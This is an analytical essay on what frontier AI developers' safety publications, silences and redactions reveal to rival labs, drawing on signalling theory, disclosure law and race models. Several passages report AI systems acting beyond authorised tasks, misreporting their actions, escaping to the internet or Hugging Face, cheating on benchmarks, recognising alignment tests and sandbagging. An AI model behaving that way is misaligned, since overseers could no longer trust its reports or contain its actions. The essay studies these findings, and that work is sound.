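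"Tying hands" means staking something that the leader loses only if it breaks its word. A stake of 30 is too small, because an aggressive leader could break its promise, exploit its advantage and still come out 20 ahead. A stake of 60 works, because the leader would lose more than it gained. Every leader would then make the promise, so the laggard still couldn't tell which kind it faces, but it could rely on the promise either way.

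Sunk costs are ones the leader pays at once, whatever it does later. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 70, because it avoids the war and also gets to exploit its advantage. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any expense that a restrained one would, so the laggard learns nothing. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader pays them later but still regardless of its conduct. Reducible costs are deposits that the leader pays now and recovers if it shows restraint, and they work if the deposit is at least 50.

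Applied to safety publications, the four kinds of cost look like this:

| Signal | Example | Would it hold back an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A published promise not to use AI against other states' sovereignty | Only if breaking it costs more than exploitation brings |
| Sunk costs | Expensive safety research, given away | No |
| Installment costs | A commitment to pay for testing and reports every year | No |
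| Reducible costs | A report documenting AI chips that the leader keeps abroad as a deposit | Only if the deposit is large enough |

The published promise is the easiest of these to make, but it is weak because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state with a decisive advantage could ignore foreign anger. Patell and Guest point out that spending on safety research also shows little about restraint, because developers and governments already want models that follow instructions.

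Deposits are more promising in theory. The United States could place many chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest admit that this is far outside what governments now consider, and that a sum that looks huge today could be trivial to a country made rich by AI. Describing such a deposit in a safety publication could not replace making one.

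The leader may also change its mind. In the example, the laggard would attack if it saw more than a 20% chance that a restrained leader would turn aggressive before gaining its advantage, even if the leader's original promise was sincere. An election or a new version of a company's policy could produce such a change. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026.

A stronger approach would be to make exploitation impossible, for instance by building AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities. Safety evaluations could help show that the models they cover lack these abilities. But the laggard would also need to be confident that there is no other, secret model, which the evaluations cannot show.

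All this assumes that the laggard is sure the advantage is coming. Patell and Guest think real adversaries are less certain. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one against them. Suppose the laggard thinks each of these three things has an independent 50% chance of being true. It would then see a 12.5% chance of being exploited, below the 20% at which it would attack, and modest reassurance may be enough to keep its estimate below that threshold.

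But a safety publication can affect all three beliefs. If a document meant to show good intentions also persuades the laggard that the first two are each 90% likely to be true, the laggard's estimate of the chance of exploitation rises to about 40%. To prevent an attack, the publication would then have to lower the laggard's estimate of hostile intent from 50% to below 25%. Patell and Guest notice this danger in some of their own proposals, such as new rules for secret AI-derived weapons, which could suggest that such weapons are on the way. They still expect the benefit to outweigh the risk in that case, since a change of rules is only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near. A detailed report on an internal model would be much stronger evidence.

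### Warnings as marketing

Another reason to doubt a warning is that it can be good publicity. A company that says its model is too dangerous for general sale also tells customers and investors that the model is very powerful. If a company gives up nothing by saying this, one with an ordinary model could say it too.

The best reply is that some warnings come with expenses that make little sense as advertising. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, and OpenAI also paused some training. A company that fears what its model might do has good reason to spend that much on monitoring. A company that only wanted attention could get most of it from the announcement alone, so unlike the leader in Patell and Guest's game, it would have little reason to take on the extra expense. However, outsiders have to take OpenAI's word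 for the 20%.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The admission reflected badly on OpenAI's competence, but it also made its model look impressive.

A self-serving warning can also be true. A rival estimating a company's frontier doesn't need to settle the company's motives, but it should give more weight to claims that outside testers have checked and to admissions that would put customers off. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview's factual errors is therefore more believable than a general statement that a model is dangerous.

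## What silence, redaction and delay tell a rival

A developer worried about what its safety publications reveal could stop publishing them, but economists who study disclosure have shown that silence is sometimes as informative as a full report.

### Why silence can give a developer away

The argument started with sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as it likes but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller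 says, the seller does best to state the true number.

Economists call this result unravelling. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a version for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. Harbaugh and To (2005) conclude that a firm has to disclose mediocre or even bad news, or its audience will suspect something worse.

Suppose four AI developers have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Readers know these values but not which developer has which, and every developer wants to look strong. If nobody publishes, readers assume each developer is at the average, 2.5. Developers 3 and 4 can improve on that by publishing, so they do. Readers then know that the two silent developers are 1 and 2 and assume each is at 1.5, so developer 2 publishes as well, and readers can infer that the one still silent is the weakest.

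The same argument applies in reverse to developers that want to look weak, as a developer may if it wants its rivals to feel no need to hurry. If readers assume that silent developers score the average of 2.5, developers 1 and 2 gain by publishing their lower scores. Readers then estimate the silent ones at 3.5, so developer 3 publishes to avoid being overestimated, and silence now identifies developer 4, the strongest.

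This second version is less convincing in practice, because weakness is harder to prove than strength. A seller can prove that a box holds at least six apples by taking out six, but has to empty the box in front of the buyer to prove that it holds at most six. Similarly, a developer can show that its model passed a test, but a failed test may only reflect poor elicitation, and the developer may have a better model it hasn't mentioned. If readers don't believe claims of weakness, developers 1 and 2 gain nothing by making them, and the silent group stays a mixture of weak and strong developers.

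Most developers would probably like to look strong to customers and investors but less strong to competitors, and the same documents reach all three groups. Silence about tests of a model's conduct is easier to interpret. Every developer wants its model to look honest, so if readers know that a developer tested for deception and published nothing, they have reason to expect a bad result.

### When readers can't draw the conclusion

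Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list the conditions for full disclosure: the party with the information always has it, the audience knows this, and disclosing it is free. Grossman also assumes that the claims are easy to check. AI developers often don't meet these conditions.

Readers may not know that a test took place. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect when the salesman is concealing something, and leaves the case where the buyer can't for later work. Suppose all four developers want to look strong, and readers think there is an even chance that each has run a certain test. A silent developer may have nothing to report, so readers credit it with a score of about 2.2. Developers 1 and 2 stay silent because their real scores are lower, and only 3 and 4 publish.

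If a company's risk framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, the company can't easily leave that test out of a system card without readers noticing. But readers don't expect a report on a model they have never heard of, so rivals could infer nothing from Anthropic's silence about Model 2 until the company described the model in August.

Publishing also takes staff time and may help competitors or attackers. In the original example, developer 2 gained half a point by publishing, because readers rated it 2 instead of 1.5. If these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 0.6 of a point, it stays silent. Readers then know that a silent developer is 1 or 2 but can't tell which.

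Some claims are too vague or too expensive to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's statement that a model is "broadly safe" has the same problem, and even an exact score is hard to verify if outsiders can't use the model. Tests by METR or the UK's AI Security Institute help, but only for the models that developers let them test.

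Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of these. Likewise, if a long system card reports eight of a possible thirty benchmark scores, a rival should treat them as the eight best.

If all these conditions held, every developer's private knowledge of its capability would become public, which would matter a great deal in race models. The conditions hold only in part, so a rival interpreting a developer's silence has to estimate how likely the developer was to have the information and, if it did, how likely it was to publish it.

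### The missing physics papers

A Soviet physicist faced this problem during the Second World War. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, after war broke out in September 1939, but journals in the neutral United States kept printing fission papers. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how American publication ended. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had tried to organise a voluntary silence early in 1939, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, partly because it feared that others would publish first. In June 1940, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee of physicists review fission papers before publication. Within a few weeks the committee had imposed total censorship on American fission research, without government involvement.

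In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet senior lieutenant who had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause, searched foreign journals for work on fission. According to Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that there must be a secret project, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin and urged him to start a Soviet programme.

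Flyorov was in a similar position to Grossman's buyers. He had good reason to think that American physicists could do this work and would normally have published it. The American silence was also stronger evidence than the British or German silence, since countries at war held back anything of possible military interest. Physicists everywhere were moving to war work, which had stopped Soviet nuclear research in 1941, but this was a weaker explanation for the American silence because American papers on fission had disappeared well before the United States entered the war.

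In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from American journals and correctly inferred that the US was working on a bomb. The same inference would have been wrong in the summer of 1940, when the US government's uranium committee was almost inactive and physicists had stopped publishing because they feared what Germany might do with their results. A developer that suddenly stops publishing on one kind of danger may likewise be worried about where the research leads, long before it has a model that can do anything alarming.

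The censorship did protect technical details. Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. Szilard pressed to keep the result secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Soviet scientists at first didn't seriously consider carbon either. Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a project existed, but not how to build a reactor.

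Flyorov guessed correctly from the silence, but his letter probably mattered less than the story suggests, because spies gave the Soviet government firmer evidence. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported the British and American effort shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, months before Flyorov wrote. The Wilson Center, an American research institute with an archive of Soviet documents, credits both Stalin's scientists and the intelligence reports for the small programme he began in late 1942 or early 1943. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that the West was working on a bomb. The New York Review of Books also doubts that the letter alone would have been decisive.

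JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a claim that the lack of an American response to the Soviet discovery of spontaneous fission helped convince the Soviets that the United States had a secret atomic project. The evidence is thin, and the same blog notes that the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939, which gave Americans another reason not to reply.

### Laws that require publication but allow gaps

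American physicists could agree to stop publishing because no law required them to publish. Large AI developers no longer have that freedom in California, where SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

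| Rule | What developers publish | What only a regulator sees | What they may leave out in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A risk framework; a report with each new model, including summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of the risks of internal use, normally every three months; reports of serious incidents | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
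| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Incident reports, due within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |

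SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Milgrom mentions truth-in-advertising laws as one reason a salesman might conceal facts but not misreport them, and this rule pushes developers the same way. A rival can trust a Californian report somewhat more than a press release, though the rule exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

None of the three rules requires a developer to publish a report on a model that it uses only internally. In California, the public report is due when the developer releases the model to others, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries on internal use in confidence. Every large developer has to send these summaries, so a rival learns nothing from knowing that one has done so. Rivals therefore learn much less from the rules about a developer's capability frontier than about models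 that will soon be on sale anyway.

### What a blacked-out passage reveals

A visible redaction lets readers know that the information exists, which is one of the conditions for unravelling. California makes the gap more conspicuous by requiring developers to describe what sort of material they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing the secret. A national security redaction in a chapter on biology suggests something different from a trade secret redaction in a chapter on training. Under the EU code, developers don't have to mark what they have left out of a summary, so readers may not notice that anything is missing.

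A redaction doesn't prove that a test result was alarming, because developers also redact for ordinary reasons. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a cyber test gave an alarming result, and the developer redacts the details of 90% of alarming results and 30% of ordinary ones. Out of 100 such tests, 18 alarming results and 24 ordinary ones would be redacted, so a rival that sees a redaction should raise its estimate from 20% to about 43%. If the developer always redacted these details, whatever the result, the estimate would stay at 20%.

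The words around a redaction can reveal more than the redaction itself, as when Anthropic called the details of its recent advance "research-sensitive" in the Mythos Preview card.

### A model withheld after its tests

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal's report did not name the evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over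 Safety Concerns*.

OpenAI held the product back, but its explanation still gave rivals useful information. Less than four weeks after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, they learned that its successor was far enough along to have a planned release month. They also learned that OpenAI had built the successor to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

Jain was more specific about how the model had changed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to make less effort when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. A competitor training agents for long tasks may well face the same trade-off, and now knows that OpenAI hasn't solved it. According to Mint, OpenAI also said that a different model had reached the outside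 internet during a training run on 20 September. Rivals could infer from this that OpenAI had at least one other advanced internal model.

OpenAI left out the scores, the names of the two evaluations and the size of the decline. The buyers in Grossman's model would assume the decline was very large. That seems too harsh, since OpenAI may not have wanted to show competitors how it tests its models. It had also volunteered bad news about its own product when few outsiders could have known about the tests.

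Shelving a product costs revenue, so rivals have some reason to believe OpenAI's safety explanation. Outsiders can't tell how much revenue OpenAI gave up, because they don't know how much better GPT-6.1 Astra was than the model already on sale. If the improvement was small, OpenAI gave up little, and a safety problem may have sounded better than a disappointing upgrade. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, relaying Reuters, reported that OpenAI gave no new release date. Rivals can't tell whether the model needs a few weeks of extra training or a long search for a new method, so they don't know how much time they have gained.

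## How much a rival could not have learned elsewhere

A competitor already knows a good deal about a developer before reading its safety publications, so a publication matters only for what it adds. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that a would-be attacker would acquire anyway, for instance by discovering it independently. The paper concerns the misuse of AI research, but the idea also applies to races between AI developers. A rival that can buy access to a model and test its coding ability gains very little when the developer publishes the same score in a system card.

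Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. In a race, the developer in this zone is probably one that is close enough behind the leader to use the published research but has no equally good model of its own.

Almost any disclosure can look harmless if you count only the information it adds. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that publishing does no damage because another group will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A series of system cards raises the same problem. Each card may add only a little to the one before, but a rival that had read none of them would know far less.

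### What rivals can find out for themselves

The simplest way for a rival to learn what a developer's models can do is to use the released one. With a paid account, a rival can run public benchmarks and its own private tests. It can also train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, which transfers some of the capability as well as information about it. Developers may respond by withholding their best models. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their large base models private, partly to prevent distillation, and to sell cheaper models that they had distilled themselves. A rival that tested only these products would not see the full capability of the company's best models.

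Independent leaderboards save rivals some of this work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR measures time horizons for public frontier models, though its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a measurement may come some time after release or not at all. Academic papers are slower still. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, uses 180 days as its default delay, close to the median time between submission and publication in its sample.

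Open-weight models are the easiest to study because anyone can download their parameters. State bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test Chinese models, and they don't need the developer's permission for those they can download. METR's *Featured Research* lists tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without the companies' involvement.

Open-weight models also show how quickly the frontier becomes public. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag in cyber capabilities seems to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, when the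 leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute has given a range of four to seven months.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag as the time between the date a closed model first scored at least as high as an open model and the open model's release. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, scored 51 on one index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months before. When GLM-5.2 was released, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

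A capability that a safety publication reveals today may be available for anyone to download in about half a year, which limits how long the information is useful to a rival. But such lags are measured from a closed model's release. For Mythos Preview, the total delay is over seven months when it includes the three months or more of internal use before a comparable product went on sale.

A rival could have learned something about Mythos Preview's abilities without its system card, even though Anthropic had restricted access to the model. Epoch AI found that serious software vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given the model to its partners. Mozilla, one of the partners, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model had found no entirely new classes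 of vulnerability. The counts can't isolate the effect of one model, because other companies' models were also getting better at finding flaws.

An engineer who moves to a competitor also knows what the old employer's internal models could do when the engineer left, though a confidentiality agreement may forbid sharing this knowledge and it quickly goes out of date. Participants in *AI Researchers' Views* expected insiders to leak news of milestones and companies to boast. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores, so rivals may learn the most flattering results without spying.

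Espionage could reveal far more than publications do, including a model's parameters. Evaluators are one possible target. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that sharing test results with more organisations raises the chance of a leak, and treats results shared before a model's release as among the most sensitive. Outsiders don't know how much rivals have already stolen, so an estimate of what a publication adds is an upper bound.

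### What only the developer can tell them

| Fact about a developer | How a rival could learn it without a safety publication |
|---|---|
| Scores of a model on general sale | By running the tests itself |
| Scores of a model with restricted access | Partly, from partners' accounts and traces of the model's use |
| Existence and abilities of an unreleased model | From a leak, a former employee or a spy |
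| How much the staff use that model | From the same people |
| Whether the developer thinks a model has crossed a threshold | Rarely, unless a sudden change in safeguards gives it away |
| The developer's doubts about its own tests | Hardly at all |

Leaks could supply some of the facts in the lower rows, but a rival can't easily tell a true leak from a rumour. A developer that publishes a false statement risks its reputation and, in California, may break the law. A leak is also unlikely to explain why a company doubts its own results.

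*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently determine what internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. Regulators need this information to carry out the oversight that could compel a company to provide it. A competitor has no such legal powers, so it depends even more on what the developer chooses to publish.

Many researchers expect laboratories to keep more of the frontier private. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views* who clearly addressed whether laboratories would release models capable of AI research, half expected the models to stay internal, and only a fifth expected a public release.

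Some facts that seem minor help date a model. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen notes that METR received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and that the model was released on 7 August. A version good enough to test therefore existed at least four weeks before customers saw it.

A developer's pace is harder to see from outside than its position. *How good is Mythos?* compared Mythos Preview with publicly released models and found it a month or two ahead on average, and roughly three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* drew the conclusion in its title from the jump on the capability index. Both can be right, because a company that has just overtaken its competitors may have progressed quickly and still be only slightly ahead. A rival with access to the models can measure the lead, but to measure the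 pace it needs a consistent series of scores that includes unreleased models.

### METR's study of Anthropic's internal models

METR published a study of Anthropic's progress on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the ECI. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

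Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. If each rate held for a full year, the difference would amount to about two and a half months of progress at the old pace, or a little over a month at the new one. The difference is only a rough measure of how far Anthropic was ahead of what outsiders could see, and 1.7 is well within METR's confidence interval.

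The unreleased models may matter more for explaining Anthropic's progress than for the number. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz argued that someone who looked only at public models could believe Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. He thinks the internal models' scores rule that out. A rival that had planned for one jump would have to plan for a lead that keeps growing.

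The study also revealed to rivals when Anthropic finished training three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it finished Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Model 3 was therefore at least five weeks old when the study appeared. METR also identified a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released, so even a complete history of its products would not include every model it has trained.

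Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this confidential information could speed up other developers. METR could say that its conclusions depended on redacted material but could not show it, and acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

The conclusions remained, and some would interest a competitor deciding whether to spend its next billion dollars on chips or on research agents. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research. METR also saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but its view of them had changed several times during the study and it was not confident.

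Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

How much this added depended on the reader. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for months. But he notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An earlier post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. Its author revised some of the post's views after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

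### How wrong the figures can be

A rival also has to decide how far to believe what it reads, because weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The higher score is closer to OpenAI's capability frontier, but the lower one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since they can all use the standard harness.

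Smaller changes in a test also affect the results. When METR (2026) used new tasks and software to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models, the estimates shifted somewhat but generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. A rival comparing two models tested in different ways should therefore ignore small differences in their results.

Cheating can greatly distort a score. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Even if time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself*, going from the lowest figure to the highest would take about a year and a half. A competitor that relied on only one figure could misjudge OpenAI's position by more than the lag between open and closed models.

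Tests also stop being informative when models become too good for them. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which every frontier model since 2024 has scored between 88% and 93%, so the remaining differences may be noise. METR's tests have too few long tasks to measure the best models well, and its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to The Decoder, METR thought its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the current best.

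Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work because a computer has to be able to mark them. In METR's *Notes*, researchers report that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest, and adds that Anthropic has not released comparable data. METR accepts that its measure of Anthropic's progress may have the same weakness, since it covers tasks that are easy to check.

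Some models notice that they are being tested. In November 2026 METR's researchers examined 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than it would in real use, so a rival has more reason to doubt a developer's claim that its model is safe than to doubt its coding scores. A model could also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and the published result would then understate the frontier.

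Self-reports are the least reliable evidence. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI tools had raised the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR doubted even that. The survey covered weaker tools from early 2026, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

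### How much one report should change a rival's estimate

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's model has crossed some capability threshold, then reads a report concluding that it has. Such reports are right 80% of the time, whether or not the model has crossed. In 100 such cases, the model has crossed in 50, and reports correctly find a crossing in 40 of those and mistakenly find one in 10 of the other 50. So 40 of the 50 reports of a crossing are correct, and the rival should now be 80% sure.

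If the rival was already 90% sure from other sources that the model had crossed, it would learn much less from the same report. In 100 such cases, the model has crossed in 90, and the report correctly shows this in 72. It also wrongly shows a crossing in 2 of the other 10. A rival that reads a report showing a crossing should therefore be 72/74, or about 97%, sure, which is a rise of 7 points instead of 30.

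A surprising report changes a rival's estimate more. If the report had concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, the rival that was 90% sure it had should have dropped to about 69%. A developer can therefore do much to correct an overestimate with one credible report, but it may need several to convince a rival that was nearly certain.

Cautious wording makes a report less informative. OpenAI first said only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Suppose a careful developer would say this in 80% of cases where its model had crossed a threshold and in 40% of cases where it had not. A rival that had put the chance of a crossing at 50% should then raise its estimate only to about 67%.

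Reports also count for less when they share a source. Two independent reports, each right 80% of the time, would together raise the rival's confidence in a claim from 50% to about 94%. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that, based on METR's report and Anthropic's own policy, Anthropic seemed already to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A rival that had read METR's report should not treat her view as a second independent finding. METR's report also relied on data from Anthropic, so the two organisations' estimates may share some errors.

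## A race model in which more information raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study how rivals act on what they know about each other's capabilities. In the model, several teams race to create the first very powerful AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the race usually becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

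Economists still cite the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in a journal in 2016, they added a caution to the abstract that the lessons hold only if the results "persist in more realistic models".

### How the race works

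Each of n teams has a capability, x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to its own s, whatever precautions the other teams took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

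Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0. If both choose complete safety, they score 0.2 and 0, and the stronger team wins with no risk of disaster. If the weaker team lowers its safety to 0.7, it scores 0.3 and wins instead, with a 30% chance of disaster.

The maximum μ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point. If μ is 10, rivals are usually several points apart, so that one point seldom changes the winner. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by dropping enough precautions.

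A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

They then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Real teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

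### What each team chooses

A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, becomes a little more likely to win, but if it wins, its AI is a little more likely to cause a disaster. In equilibrium these two effects balance.

**No information.** No team knows its own capability or any other team's. The teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its s by ε, it can overtake a rival that was just ahead of it. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of width μ, so the cut raises the team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the gain from the cut is es × ε/μ. The loss is ε/n, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses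 complete safety.

**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Suppose there are two teams, and each sets its safety at the same fixed fraction k of its capability. An extra point of capability then adds 1 − k to a team's score, so cutting safety by ε lets a team overtake any rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher than its own. The chance that the rival is in that range is ε/((1 − k)μ), and overtaking it is worth e × kx. The expected loss from the cut is ε times the team's chance of winning, x/μ, which is the chance that the rival is weaker. When the expected gain and loss are equal, x and μ cancel, leaving ek = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e). With n teams, any of the n − 1 rivals might be just ahead, and the same steps give s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they already expect to win.

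**Public information.** Every team knows every other team's capability, so only the leader and the second-place team matter. Let Δ be the capability gap between them. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as es is no greater than Δ. The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

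The laggard's choice of safety level keeps the leader from being more careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, get the same result as a limiting case of a broader model. They also derive the laggard's safety level, which is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, the laggard takes no precautions and still only just loses, so the leader would be overtaken if it were any more careful.

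### Close races and distant ones

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the no-information formula gives s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. With private information, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%.

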